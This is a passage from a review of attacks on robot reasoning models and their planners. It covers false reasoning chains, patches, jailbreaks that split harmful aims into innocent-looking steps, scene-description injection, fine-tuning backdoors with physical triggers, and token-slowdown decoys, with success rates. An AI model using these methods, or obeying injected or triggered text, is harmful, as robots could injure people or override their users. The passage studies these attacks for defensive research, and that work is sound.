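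Generating new reasoning frequently probably protects a robot against some attacks and not others. DeepThinkVLA starts a new chain from the current image and the instruction after every ten time steps, without carrying over its earlier text. In one example from Yin and colleagues, the robot dropped some butter, and the model wrote again that the butter had to go into the basket and picked it up. A single false chain might be replaced in the same way. But a misleading instruction or a patch on the table is still there the next time the model reasons. An attack that builds up over several turns of conversation, as FicDetail does, would be weakened more, because the model doesn't carry earlier turns forward.

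All of this makes attacks on text models less likely to work unchanged on robots, especially jailbreaks. It is a much weaker reason to expect adapted attacks to fail, and in some ways a structured chain makes the attacker's job easier. A text model writing a long solution to a math problem has several chances to recover from a mistake, whereas a robot's chain may have no further steps between a wrong box and the movement. *TRAP* showed that a wrong box or path can redirect the arm.

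A structured chain also states the robot's goal, which gives the attacker a specific target. Huang, Zhu and colleagues obtained their target chains by giving the same robot the attacker's instruction, such as to pick up the knife, and recording its output. With GraspVLA, they attacked only the bounding boxes, not the grasp pose, because boxes are easy to obtain.

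## Whether the robot's actions depend on its reasoning

An attacker who puts a false box or a false sentence into a robot's reasoning chain gains something only if the movement changes as a result. To measure this, an experimenter has to intervene. In the notation used earlier, the experimenter replaces the chain *R* with a different chain *R′*, keeps the observation *O* and the instruction *I* the same, and compares

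$$P(a \mid R, O, I) \quad \text{with} \quad P(a \mid R', O, I)$$

The more the two distributions differ, the more strongly the robot's actions depend on its reasoning. Watching an unaltered robot is not enough to show this dependence, because a misread image can cause both wrong reasoning and a wrong movement, as may have happened with ECoT's mislabeled hammer.

The choice of *R′* also determines what a test can show. Experimenters have hidden the chain, filled it with random content, and replaced it with one that makes sense for a different task. Hiding the chain shows whether the robot needs one, and random content shows whether a bad chain can disrupt the robot. Only the replacement from a different task shows whether the arm will go to the knife because the chain points there, which is the kind of control an attacker usually wants.

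Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, set out a much stricter standard for driving models. They divide the chain into stages, such as a scene description, a justification and a maneuver, and call it mechanistically faithful if each stage affects the action only by way of the stages that follow it. The observation then has no separate route to the action. In the notation above, a replacement chain *R′* would have to satisfy

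$$P(a \mid R', O, I) = P(a \mid R')$$

If someone overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car has to turn right, even if the camera shows a reason to go straight. In the reasoning VLAs in *TRAP*, by contrast, the action step also receives the image and the instruction. An attack may still work on them if the reasoning only partly determines the action.

### What reasoning adds during training

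Huang, Zhu and colleagues gave the ECoT-Lite study as one of two reasons for doubting that text attacks would transfer. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025), which reports that study, compares three explanations of why reasoning helps robots. Learning to reason might improve the model's internal representations, the reasoning chain might act as a scaffold that makes actions easier to learn, or the extra tokens might simply give the model more computation.

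Two of the training methods matter most here. In reasoning pre-training, the model first learns to generate reasoning chains and then trains on actions alone. In reasoning dropout, it trains on chains followed by actions, but some examples omit the chain so an engineer can switch the reasoning off at run time. The table compares both methods with a standard VLA and with full ECoT. LIBERO-90 has 90 simulated tasks, and the real-robot tasks come from the BridgeData V2 set-up.

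| Training method | Chain at run time | Success on LIBERO-90 | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard VLA | No | 82.0% | 50.5% |
| Reasoning pre-training | No | 87.1% | 69.4% |
| Reasoning dropout | No | 89.4% | 60.4% |
| Full ECoT | Yes | 90.8% | 77.5% |

Adding meaningless tokens lowered success on LIBERO-90 to 79–80%, so extra computation does not explain the gain. Supplying reasoning chains during training without teaching the model to generate them raised success only slightly, to 84.1%, so the gain seems to come mainly from learning to generate the reasoning.

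In simulation, the dropout model did almost as well without a chain as full ECoT did with one. Chen and colleagues suspect that the LIBERO-90 chains vary so little that the model can memorize their contents. On the real robot, where tasks were more diverse, full ECoT led the dropout model by 17 points, and the dropout model more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. On tasks that involved reaching for a named item, such as a wrench or a mallet, full ECoT succeeded 66.7% of the time and the dropout model 22.2%. The real-robot figures have standard errors of 4 to 5 points, so the 17-point gap is unlikely to be noise.

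The claim that reasoning helps mainly during training fits the simulated results better than the real ones. On the real robot, full ECoT scored 27 points higher than the standard VLA, while pre-training alone scored 19 points higher and dropout 10.

Even if the claim were true everywhere, it would not show that a model ignores its chain at run time. Chen and colleagues removed the chain but did not replace it with a false one, and a model that can act without a chain may still follow a false one. Some of the chains they print contain wrong details, and the robot succeeded anyway, so not every error does harm. But those errors were accidental, not chosen to point the arm at another object.

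### A missing chain and a bad chain

DeepThinkVLA writes a short paragraph of reasoning before each stretch of movement. Yin and colleagues tested what happened when they replaced this reasoning with placeholders or random content. Average success on LIBERO was 96.8% with the normal reasoning, 96.5% with placeholders and 85.1% with random content. The robot hardly needed the reasoning, but random content lowered its success rate by almost 12 points.

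Most of the drop in success came in LIBERO-Goal, the group of tasks in which the robot cannot tell from the scene what the user wants. Success fell from 96.8% to 60.2% in that group, but only from 99.0% to 97.8% in the group that varies the objects. The robot had the correct instruction in both groups, so the random text seems to have interfered with identifying the task more than with moving the arm.

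Yin and colleagues explain the pattern as "dual-channel" behavior, in which the model uses a coherent chain when it has one and otherwise relies on a strong link between what it sees and how it moves. That seems plausible, but random text is also unlike anything in the model's training data and could disrupt it for that reason alone. The result shows that the chain can affect the action, but it doesn't show that an attacker could use the chain to choose the action.

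A comparison by Yin and colleagues also supports Chen and colleagues' account of training. The model trained with chains reached 97.0% when it used them and 96.5% when they were masked at run time, while the same architecture retrained without chains reached 93.8%. Most of the benefit therefore remained when the model had no chain to read. Together with the random-content test, this weakens the inference from ECoT-Lite, because a model can get most of the benefit of reasoning from training and still be vulnerable to a bad chain.

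### Two conditions for useful reasoning

Yin and colleagues argue that a chain helps a robot only under two conditions, which they call decoding alignment and causal alignment.

Decoding alignment means generating words and movements in ways that suit each. The model should generate words one at a time, because each depends on the words before it, but it can generate the numbers in a movement together. When Yin and colleagues added reasoning chains to π0-FAST, a VLA model that generates everything token by token, average success fell from 85.5% to 81.3% and each decision took four times as long. With imitation training and a decoder that handles words and movements differently, adding similar chains raised average success from 92.7% to 96.8%.

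Causal alignment means that the reasoning chain affects whether the task succeeds. A model trained only to imitate examples might learn to write plausible chains that don't affect its actions. Yin and colleagues therefore added reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for completing the task and for keeping the chain in the right format, but not for what the chain contained.

Yin and colleagues then restricted the movement of the robot's joints, so that familiar movements no longer worked as before. Success fell by 31.6 points for π0-FAST without reasoning, by 32.0 for DeepThinkVLA after imitation training, and by 24.4 for DeepThinkVLA after reinforcement learning. Masking the reasoning chain increased the drop after reinforcement learning to 27.7 points. They conclude that the chain played no part in adapting to the new conditions until reinforcement learning linked it to success.

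The paper's own figures make that conclusion doubtful. With the joints restricted, masking the chain lowered the imitation-trained model's success by 4.3 points, from 64.8% to 60.5%, and lowered success after reinforcement learning by 3.8 points, from 72.6% to 68.8%. By this measure the chain mattered about equally in both models, and much of the improvement from reinforcement learning remained when the chain was masked. A robot trained only by imitation may therefore still be vulnerable to a corrupted chain.

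### When the chain and the instruction conflict

Huang, Zhu and colleagues ran the swap in simulation before they built their patches. They had a model generate a reasoning chain for one instruction, such as picking up the apple, then gave the action step a different instruction, such as picking up the knife. They repeated this at every step, so the chain matched the current picture but not the action step's instruction. In a separate test, they left the chain unchanged and hid the instruction from the action step. They used ten tasks for each suite.

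| Model | Normal success | Success with the instruction hidden | Conflict: completes the chain's task | Conflict: completes the instruction's task | Mean trajectory score in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraspVLA | 94.20% | 92.60% | 94.20% | 0.00% | 0.53 |
| InstructVLA | 45.23% | 39.95% | 16.42% | 13.43% | 0.05 |
| MolmoAct | 50.40% | 17.35% | 12.94% | 16.26% | 0.05 |

The trajectory score captures cases in which the arm sets off toward an object but does not complete the task. It compares the arm's path *T* with two reference paths, one for the chain's task (*A*) and one for the instruction's task (*B*):

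$$\text{Score}(T) = \frac{\text{sim}(T, T_A) - \text{sim}(T, T_B)}{\text{sim}(T, T_A) + \text{sim}(T, T_B)}$$

The similarity, from 0 to 1, comes from dynamic time warping, which lines up two paths even if the arm moved faster along one of them. A score near 1 means that the arm's path resembled the reference path for the chain's task, and a score near −1 means that it resembled the reference path for the instruction's task. If the similarities were 0.6 and 0.2, the score would be 0.5, close to GraspVLA's average. A score near 0 is harder to interpret, because the path may resemble both references equally well or equally badly.

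When its reasoning chain and its instruction gave different tasks, GraspVLA did the chain's task at its normal success rate and never did what the instruction asked. This probably reflects its design. The model only grasps objects, so once it has a box around the target and a grasp pose, the instruction adds very little.

InstructVLA shows that a robot's written reasoning can be enough to act on without clearly overriding the instruction. The model lost only about five points when the instruction was hidden, so the subtask it had written contained nearly everything it needed. But when the reasoning and the instruction conflicted, neither clearly had more influence on the robot's actions.

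MolmoAct depended much more on the instruction and kept only about a third of its normal success without it. This may be because a path of a few points shows where the gripper should go but not what it should do there.

For these two models, conflict more often stopped the robot from working than redirected it. InstructVLA's success on the user's task fell by about 32 points, from 45.23% to 13.43%, while it did the chain's task in only 16.42% of trials. MolmoAct's success fell by about 34 points, and it did the chain's task in 12.94% of trials. This would be useful to an attacker who only wants the robot to fail, but it would often not work for one who wants the robot to pick up the knife.

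Huang, Zhu and colleagues describe the chain and the instruction as competing for control, which fits these results. Their abstract's statement that the chain "strongly governs action generation" fits GraspVLA much better than the other two models. The comparison between models is imperfect because they tested GraspVLA in LIBERO and the other two in SimplerEnv, where both had much lower baseline success.

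The swap also gives the attacker an advantage that a real attack may lack, because the model had generated each false chain itself for a feasible task in the same scene. *TRAP*'s patch attack has to make the model produce such a chain from an altered image while the user's instruction stays the same.

### Correct plans and wrong movements

A robot's movements can also fail to match its reasoning when no one is attacking it. *Do What You Say* (2025) examines this mismatch between a model's written plan and the physical outcome, which Wu, Li and colleagues call the embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap. Their model, a fine-tuned version of π0, switches between writing text and generating movements. On the kinds of tasks it was trained on, its plans were 100% accurate, and most failures came from movements that did not carry them out. In one example, the plan was to pick up a can of soup,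 but the arm picked up the cream cheese.

This is weaker evidence than an intervention would give about whether the model's actions depend on its reasoning, because a model can fail either by ignoring its plan or by following it clumsily. Taking the cream cheese looks more like ignoring the plan, but the model may have mistaken one package for the other.

To close the gap, Wu, Li and colleagues have the model propose several sequences of movements and simulate the outcome of each. A separate vision-language model then picks the sequence whose outcome best matches the plan. They report that this method improved success by 8% on familiar tasks and beat earlier methods by up to 15% on tasks that combined known skills in new ways.

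The method could make corrupted reasoning more dangerous, though, because the check compares the outcome with the robot's plan, not with the user's instruction. If an attacker had changed the plan from the apple to the knife, the check would favor movements that pick up the knife. This is an inference from the design, but it suggests that engineers who make a robot follow its reasoning more closely also need to protect that reasoning.

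Foutter and colleagues found a similar mismatch in driving. They compared two versions of Alpamayo, NVIDIA's family of driving models that explain a decision before planning a path. One version was trained only on annotated examples, and the other was also trained with reinforcement learning. For 200 driving samples, an annotator judged whether the two versions' explanations differed in substance and whether each matched the scene. The researchers then checked which version's planned path was closer to the one an expert driver took.

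Reinforcement learning often improved the path even when the explanation stayed the same or got worse. The path's sideways accuracy improved most reliably when the annotator also preferred the new explanation. Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasoning quality and path quality inconclusive.

Their paper uses "coupling" to mean this link between two kinds of quality, which differs from coupling measured by intervention, because nobody changed an explanation while holding the model and the scene fixed. The two versions also have different parameters, so the second could have become better at steering while depending on its explanation just as much. The study is a good reason not to treat a sensible explanation as proof of sensible driving, but it doesn't show how Alpamayo would react to a false explanation.

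Foutter and colleagues also trained their own driving model with a critic, a second model that rewards agreement between the scene, the explanation and the path. On driving scenes from Germany, the path matched the explanation in 59.1% of cases after training for accuracy alone, and in 71.1% with the critic. They note that agreement does not show that the path depends on the explanation, because a model could compute its path some other way and write an explanation that happens to fit.

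In a final test, they used an image generator to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 of these scenes. Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the hazard in its explanation 16.9% of the time and in its path 15.4% of the time, but did both consistently only 4.6% of the time. In one scene, it planned to yield to a cyclist and then steered without slowing down. The model trained with the critic reached 7.6%, a difference of about two scenes. AI-generated images were also new to all the models, which may partly explain the low scores.

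### A model whose actions do not use the current chain

An engineer can also remove coupling by design. Lu, You and colleagues (2026), in *TacitVLA*, trained pairs of models on the same data and reasoning text. In one model of each pair, the action decoder could read the chain. In the other, TacitVLA, they blocked it from doing so. With *c* for everything the model has before it reasons, including the image and the instruction, and *r* for the current chain, the two are

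$$\text{Explicit reasoning: } \pi(a_t \mid c_t, r_t) \qquad \text{TacitVLA: } \pi(a_t \mid c_t)$$

They also trained a third model without reasoning. Comparing the first two models is a cleaner test than ECoT-Lite of whether the action decoder needs to read the reasoning chain, because those two models differ only in what the decoder can read.

The two reasoning models performed about equally well. On LIBERO-Plus, a harder version of LIBERO with changes to things like camera angle and lighting, TacitVLA succeeded 72.9% of the time, compared with 73.5% for explicit reasoning and 67.6% for no reasoning. In simulated driving, the scores were 52.5%, 52.3% and 46.4%. TacitVLA was also much faster than explicit reasoning, taking 147 milliseconds per decision on LIBERO instead of 495. Lu, You and colleagues point out that the model generates the chain from *c* alone, so reading it back gives the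 action decoder more computation but no new information. This is no longer true under attack, because the edited chain contains the attacker's false target.

Some tasks require memory, such as pressing a button a certain number of times. For these, TacitVLA keeps a ledger, a written list of past subtasks that is part of *c*. It chooses a movement first and writes the next entry while the arm is moving. The delay before each movement is then

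$$T_{\text{action}} + \max(0,\; T_{\text{reason}} - T_{\text{exec}})$$

where the three times are those needed to compute the movement, write the entry and carry out the movement. In one set of counting tasks, computing the movement took 127 milliseconds and writing the entry 93. The movement itself lasted 800, so the writing added no delay.

Lu, You and colleagues measured performance and speed, so we have to infer the consequences for attacks from the design. Editing the current chain can no longer change the current movement. On tasks without memory, TacitVLA doesn't generate a chain at all when it is deployed, so an attacker has no chain to edit. An adversarial patch that works only through the chain would also fail.

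A patch could still change the robot's actions without acting through its reasoning. The backbone processes the image before it generates any reasoning, and the action decoder receives the resulting representation. If a patch made the backbone represent the knife as an apple, the arm could go to the knife. A misleading instruction or a backdoor planted in the model's parameters can also affect the action decoder directly.

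The ledger is probably the most vulnerable part, because a false entry stays in the context for every later decision. If an attacker added an entry for a button press that never happened, the robot might stop one press early. The robot seems to rely on these entries. In a button-pressing task where only the ledger holds the count, TacitVLA succeeded 74.3% of the time, compared with 7.7% for the model with neither a ledger nor training in reasoning.

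Removing coupling also makes the chain less useful for monitoring. TacitVLA can still write out its reasoning for an engineer to read, but a chain that includes the apple would not guarantee that the arm was moving toward it. Huang, Zhu and colleagues suggest detecting attacks by checking whether the chain matches the user's instruction. An attack on TacitVLA that changed only the movement would pass that check.

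## Attacks through the instruction and the prompt context

Many attacks on text models require only a way to add text to the model's input. A robot may receive text from several sources, including the user's instruction, a written description of the scene and notes that its software retrieves. In some robots, a language-model planner reads this text and writes a plan in words or code, which separate software carries out. In others, a vision-language-action (VLA) model reads the instruction and outputs the movements directly.

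A planner is often a general-purpose chatbot model, so it may refuse a harmful request, and a jailbreak tries to overcome that refusal. But many planners output a plan without a reasoning chain, so an attack on one of them can show that the plan is easy to corrupt but can't show anything about reasoning. In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, a survey covering 58 attacks, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) use a stricter criterion. Even when a malicious prompt leads to a faulty chain, they count it as an attack on the instruction, and they reserve the reasoning category for attacks that target the reasoning directly.

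### Chatbot jailbreaks on a robot planner

In *BadRobot*, the most direct test of whether existing jailbreaks work unchanged on robots, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) collected 100 jailbreak prompts from forums and other public sources, 20 of each of five types. They combined these with their own requests for harmful physical actions and gave them to a planner, GPT-4-turbo, which returned a spoken reply and a list of actions from a fixed set. An attempt succeeded if it led to the harmful action.

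Requests without a jailbreak prompt succeeded 25% of the time. Adding a jailbreak prompt lowered the success rate to 14% for prompts that told the model to simulate a different AI, 3% for role-play prompts, and 1% for prompts that dictated the form of the answer.

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons. First, the planner's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) tells it that it is a robot assistant with certain actions available, but a jailbreak prompt usually assigns another role or output format. When a jailbreak did get through, the model tended to drop the robot role and so failed to act as a robot. Second, the harmful requests usually paired with jailbreak prompts ask for text, not for actions a robot arm could carry out.

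The requests in this test were already physical, so the low scores are evidence only for the clash with the system prompt. That clash has little to do with having a body, since any software agent with a firm role and a strict output format would probably resist the same prompts.

Attacks redesigned for the planner succeeded much more often. Zhang and colleagues built three. The first uses role-play that fits the robot's role, the second exploits safety training that is weaker on structured output than on prose, and the third describes a harmful act in different terms so that the planner fails to recognize it. They succeeded 83%, 66% and 65% of the time on GPT-4-turbo, and 45–54% of the time on GPT-4o, compared with 24% for plain requests on GPT-4o. The weakness in structured output is specific to systems that act. In one example, the planner apologized and refused in its spoken reply, which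 would count as a refusal if only the reply were scored, but its action list still contained the harmful movement.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) adapted GCG, a white-box attack on text models, in *Exploring the Robustness of Decision-Level Through Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Embodied Models*. GCG uses gradients to compute text that makes a model more likely to give the answer the attacker wants. They argue that text attacks do not carry over directly to robot planners, because a planner's output has to fit a particular scene. They kept GCG's search but started it from words related to the attacker's task and compared each step of the resulting plan with that task. Their test set, EIRAD, has 500 cases with a specific target and 500 in which any irrelevant plan counts as a success. They report a higher success rate than GCG or another text attack, AutoDAN, but they judged success from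 the text of the plan, not from what a robot did with it.

### Steps that look harmless

By 2026, researchers were attacking planners with methods less like those used on chatbots. Huang, Yang and colleagues used action-level manipulation, which breaks a harmful aim into innocent-looking steps, to get more than 80% of malicious inputs past the safeguards of each of eight language models. One of these, DeepSeek-R1-14B, writes a reasoning chain before it answers, so reasoning did not stop most of the malicious inputs. But nobody altered that chain or tested the same model without it, so the result doesn't show whether the chain helped or hindered the attack.

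They also tested the attack with parts removed. With GPT-4o as the planner, 27.4% of plainly worded harmful instructions got past the safeguards, and the robot carried out 26.4% of those, or about 7% of the total. The full attack raised this to about 72%. The figure dropped to about 48% without the part that disguises the aim, and to about 37% without the part that checks whether the robot could perform the steps. Making the plan workable therefore mattered more than hiding its purpose. Jailbreaks such as H-CoT don't need this check because they only have to produce text.

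*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested guardrails, which are separate programs that inspect a robot's instructions, plans or actions and block the dangerous ones. The paper ran five existing attacks, including the three from BadRobot, on 300 harmful household instructions in a simulator. With no guardrail, the harmful outcome occurred in 47.74% of trials with GPT-4o as the planner and 41.91% with DeepSeek-V3.2. The paper prompted both models to output actions directly, so these figures do not measure how well the attacks work on reasoning chains. It also gives no success rate for the same instructions without an attack, so it is hard to tell how much the attacks added.

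One of the five attacks, POEX, tests transfer in the technical sense. The attacker computes a string of text on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and appends it to instructions for a different planner. With GPT-4o as the planner, the string led to the harmful outcome in 53.20% of trials. Attack text can evidently work on a language model other than the one it was computed on when both act as planners, but the difference between two such models is smaller than that between a chatbot and a VLA model.

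The strongest guardrail, RoboSafe, checks every action just before the robot performs it. It cut harmful outcomes with GPT-4o to 5.75%, but it also blocked 91% of safe instructions, and the robot completed only 11.33% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 64.77% without a guardrail. Two other guardrails, Llama Guard and EMBGuard, were less effective when they received the camera image along with the text. For example, when EMBGuard checked requests before planning, adding the image raised harmful outcomes from 19.72% to 32.37%. Wang, Wang and colleagues suggest that a picture full of ordinary household objects dilutes the warning signs in the text.

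### Corrupting the plan and getting it executed

Many planners receive no camera input. Other software gives them a text description of which objects are present, where they are, what the robot can do with them and the result of the last action. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*, attacked this description without changing the user's instruction. Their attack, Environment State-Text Injection (ESTI), replaces some of the facts with false ones that serve the attacker's goal. For instance, if the description swapped the positions of the apple and the knife, a planner following the instruction "pick up the apple" could send the arm to the knife. Liu, Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker can alter the description and do not test how someone would gain that access.

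Each attack has two success rates. It succeeds at the planning level if the robot's plan includes the attacker's goal, and at the execution level if that goal has come true in the simulated world by the end. Both rates cover only tasks that the robot completed without an attack, and all the attacker's goals were possible in the scene. The averages below come from three simulated environments.

| Planner | Plan adopts the attacker's goal | Attacker's goal comes true |
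|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.12% | 45.75% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 79.06% | 46.44% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 97.04% | 47.77% |

About half of the corrupted plans failed with DeepSeek and Qwen. A plan can fail because an object is out of reach, a necessary step is missing, or the robot has no command for the action. Attacks corrupted GPT-5.6-luna's plans less often than the other two models' plans, but attackers achieved their goal about as often, so resistance at the planning level did not make the robot safer.

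This protection is accidental and will probably shrink as robots improve. Without any attack, the planners completed only 25–70% of ordinary tasks, depending on the model and the environment, so the gap between planning and execution may largely reflect clumsy robots. Studies that score only the plan, such as the one by Liu, Chen and colleagues, may therefore count as successes attacks that a robot would never have completed.

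Liu, Wang and colleagues also ran older attacks on the same 2026 planners, along with a plain command inserted into the scene description. Inserting the command is a form of indirect prompt injection, a common attack on software agents that read web pages and documents. The results in AI2-THOR, a household simulator, are below, with planning-level success first and execution-level success second.

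| Attack | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna | Qwen-3.6-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESTI | 100% / 48.08% | 47.62% / 34.29% | 100% / 50.49% |
| Inserted command | 88.46% / 37.50% | 6.67% / 6.67% | 5.83% / 4.85% |
| EIRAD's computed text | 17.31% / 12.50% | 6.67% / 6.67% | 6.80% / 6.80% |
| BadRobot's role-play | 8.65% / 6.73% | 5.71% / 5.71% | 6.80% / 6.80% |

Attacks from 2024 still work on current models in the other two environments. In VoxPoser, a system for moving objects on a table, BadRobot's role-play corrupted the plans of all three models 74–90% of the time. How a developer connects the language model to the robot seems to matter at least as much as the choice of model.

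ESTI's advantage came from false facts that suited the description and agreed with one another. When Liu, Wang and colleagues put the false information in a form that did not suit its place in the description, planning-level success with DeepSeek in AI2-THOR fell from 100% to 12.5%. When the altered facts contradicted one another, it fell to 37.5%. The attack resembles a Preemptive Answer attack more than a jailbreak, because the planner receives a false statement and then plans as usual. However, the researchers recorded plans and outcomes but not reasoning chains, so the experiment cannot show whether false facts distort a chain in the way that a false answer does.

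They also tried the attack once on a real humanoid robot. Its user had asked it to walk a route and return to the start, but the false description led it to leave the route and head for a computer. The robot's planner received no camera images, so the researchers wrote the description by hand.

### Planners with a backdoor in their reasoning

The planners in *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?* (Jiao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) read a description of a traffic scene or a household task, write out their reasoning step by step, and then decide what the car or robot should do. They used GPT-3.5, LLaMA-2 and PaLM 2, all long out of date.

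BALD is a backdoor that an attacker plants during fine-tuning. The attacker adds training examples in which a trigger leads to misleading reasoning and a dangerous decision, then publishes the model for others to download. The trigger can be a word in the prompt, a situation in the physical scene, or a word in a stored document that the planner's software retrieves for similar scenes. A physical situation is the most practical trigger because the attacker only has to place an object by the road and needs no access to the running system.

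Attacks triggered by a word worked every time in both driving tests and in the home simulator. Attacks triggered by a situation worked 36–100% of the time in the driving tests and 85% of the time in the home simulator, where one robot that was asked to wash the dishes put a knife on the bed instead. Attacks through poisoned stored documents worked 95–100% of the time in one driving test but only 35.5% in the other, because the software often failed to retrieve the poisoned document.

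Jiao and colleagues scored the final decision, and their poisoned examples changed both the reasoning and the decision. The trigger may therefore have affected the decision directly rather than through the reasoning, as sometimes happened in ShadowCoT.

The comparison with BadChain is more useful for the question of transfer. BadChain, a prompt backdoor that corrupts worked examples, had an average success rate above 85% on general reasoning problems such as arithmetic. On the embodied planners, it succeeded 5.6–48.4% of the time in the driving tests and 20% in the home. BadChain is one of the few reasoning attacks with results on both text problems and embodied tasks, and at first sight those results support the doubts in *TRAP*.

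But besides using different tasks, Jiao and colleagues had fine-tuned their driving and household planners, whereas the earlier results came from language models without that training. They attribute the drop to both task complexity and fine-tuning. Running BadChain on the original models with driving problems, or on the fine-tuned models with arithmetic, would have separated the two explanations. If fine-tuning is the main cause, the result might still extend to VLA models, which are fine-tuned much more heavily on robot data.

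### Jailbreaking a model that never refuses

"Jailbreaking" usually means getting a model to do something it was trained to refuse, so the usual meaning doesn't apply to a VLA model that never learned to refuse. An attacker who can give the instruction can ask for a knife directly, and only the robot's skill limits whether it complies. A trick is useful when someone else is in charge of the robot and the attacker can change only part of what it reads. In that case, "jailbreaking" a VLA model means taking control away from the user, and the resulting movement may be harmless in itself.

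The two meanings need different baselines. For a planner, the natural baseline is how often it complies with a plain harmful request, which was 25% in BadRobot. For a VLA model, it is how often the robot completes the user's task when given the unaltered instruction.

Jones and colleagues (2025) applied a text-attack method for language models to VLA models. This is adapted transfer, because the method stays the same but the attacker's target is a movement instead of a sentence. Such an attack does not require a reasoning chain, so its success would show that VLA models share language models' weakness to hostile text, but not whether they also share a weakness in reasoning.

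### Small edits to the instruction

*SABER* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to attack VLA models by making small changes to the user's instruction. The attack is black-box, and the attacking model learns from how the simulated robot behaves after each change. It can alter letters, replace or remove words, or insert a short clause, within a limit on total edits. Each attack has one of three goals: to make the task fail, to make the robot take more steps than necessary, or to cause more violations such as collisions and excessive force.

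The six VLA models tested on LIBERO all complete more than 90% of the tasks without an attack. On average, the trained attack model's edits reduced task success by 20.6%, lengthened the action sequences by 55% and increased violations by 33%. An attacker that used GPT instead needed more than twice as many character edits and had weaker effects.

Two of the six models, DeepThinkVLA and InternVLA-M1, generate some form of reasoning that an engineer can inspect. Wu, Shi and colleagues do not describe the other four (π0, π0.5, X-VLA and GR00T-N1.5) as reasoning models. The 20.6% average includes both kinds, so we can't tell from it whether a reasoning chain makes a robot easier or harder to mislead.

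The average is hard to interpret for two other reasons. First, some of the permitted edits can change what the instruction asks for. If an edit replaced "apple" with "knife" and the robot picked up the knife, the simulator would record a failure even though the robot had followed the instruction it was given. Second, Cui found that VLA models are sensitive to wording even without an attacker. A comparison with harmless rewordings of the same size would show how much of the damage comes from the attacker's choice of edits and how much from this general sensitivity to wording.

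None of the three goals requires the robot to do something the attacker has chosen. SABER therefore tests sabotage and provides little evidence about the hijacking that *TRAP* studies. DeepThinkVLA would be worth a closer look, because an experimenter could check whether its written reasoning went wrong along with the robot's movement.

### Which of these results are transfer

The classification below is based on what the attacker reused. GCG's search counts as adapted because it computes new text for each target. BadChain also counts as adapted because its corrupted examples have to be about driving or housework. ESTI is a borderline case because its text enters the same way as in indirect prompt injection, but it exploits the planner's trust in facts about the scene.

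| Attack | Target | Reasoning chain in the tested models | Type of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak prompts, tested by Zhang and colleagues | Planner | None in the output format | Unchanged, and mostly failed |
| BadRobot's own three attacks | Planner | None in the output format | Adapted |
| EIRAD | Planner | None recorded, only the plan | Adapted |
| Action-level manipulation | Planner | In DeepSeek-R1-14B | Neither, designed for robots |
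| ESTI | Planner | None recorded, only the plan | Neither, designed for robots |
| BadChain, tested by Jiao and colleagues | Planner | Yes | Adapted, with low success |
| BALD | Planner | Yes | Adapted |
| The method of Jones and colleagues | VLA model | Not needed for the attack | Adapted |
| SABER | VLA model | In two of six models | Neither, trained on robots |

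## Making a robot's model think too long

An attacker can also harm a robot by slowing its reasoning, without changing its instruction, goal or plan. Most reasoning models generate their chain of thought one token at a time, so text that makes the chain longer delays the movement that follows. Researchers call this an overthinking or slowdown attack. For example, a car that decides to brake several seconds late may still hit a pedestrian.

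Robots can be very sensitive to delay. In simulation, *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had VLA models handle objects moving at 0.1 meters per second. A delay of 100 milliseconds cut success from 71.5% to 40.5% on one task, and from 86.5% to 74.0% on another. The object moved while the model was computing, and the arm stood still until the model finished. In the standard LIBERO tasks nothing moves by itself, so a delay lengthens the task without directly changing the outcome. An attack that only slows the model would therefore barely affect the success rates that most studies of attacks on robots report.

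### From tokens to seconds

The time a model takes to reach a decision is roughly

$$T = T_0 + \frac{n}{v}$$

where *n* is the number of tokens it generates, *v* is how many it generates per second, and *T* with subscript 0 is the time for everything else, such as processing the image.

*Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (Han, Wu and Chen, 2026) gives an example that fits this formula well. A vision-language model had to decide what a vehicle should do from a picture of a road scene. It generated 115 tokens in 8.2 seconds when irrelevant text was added to the picture, and 714 tokens in 47.7 seconds when attack text was put in the same place. The 599 extra tokens took 39.5 extra seconds, or about 15 tokens per second. At that rate, generating tokens accounts for all but 0.6 seconds of each response. For a third response of 392 tokens, the formula predicts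 26.5 seconds, and the measured time was 26.8.

Nearly all of the delay came from the length of the response. But 8.2 seconds is already far too slow for emergency braking, so this model could only have served as a slow planner alongside a faster system.

### OverThink and its decoy problems

The best-known attack of this kind, *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025), targets text models. The attacker hides a decoy problem in a web page or document that a chatbot retrieves to answer a user's question. The model works through the decoy in its reasoning, which the user usually can't see, but still answers the question correctly, so the user has little reason to suspect anything. The attack mainly harms the company that pays for the extra tokens.

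A decoy can work well without being hard for people. Three reasoning models used an average of 21,080 tokens on a Sudoku puzzle, compared with 8,923 on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suspect that models reason longest on problems with many small, checkable steps, because each check is a chance to go back and try again. The attack also has to give the model a plausible reason to solve the decoy, so the surrounding text presents the solution as necessary for answering the user.

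Researchers tested one version of the attack on nine models and five sets of questions. Reasoning length increased most for OpenAI's o1 on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. Its average rose from 160 tokens to 7,440, about 46 times as many, while accuracy stayed at 100%. For the other models and question sets, accuracy usually changed by no more than ten percentage points.

The factor of 46 on SQuAD reflects the questions as much as the attack. Under attack, o1 used between 7,150 and 7,710 tokens on all five sets, but SQuAD needed the least reasoning without the attack. On murder mysteries, where o1 normally used 1,300 tokens, the factor was only 6.

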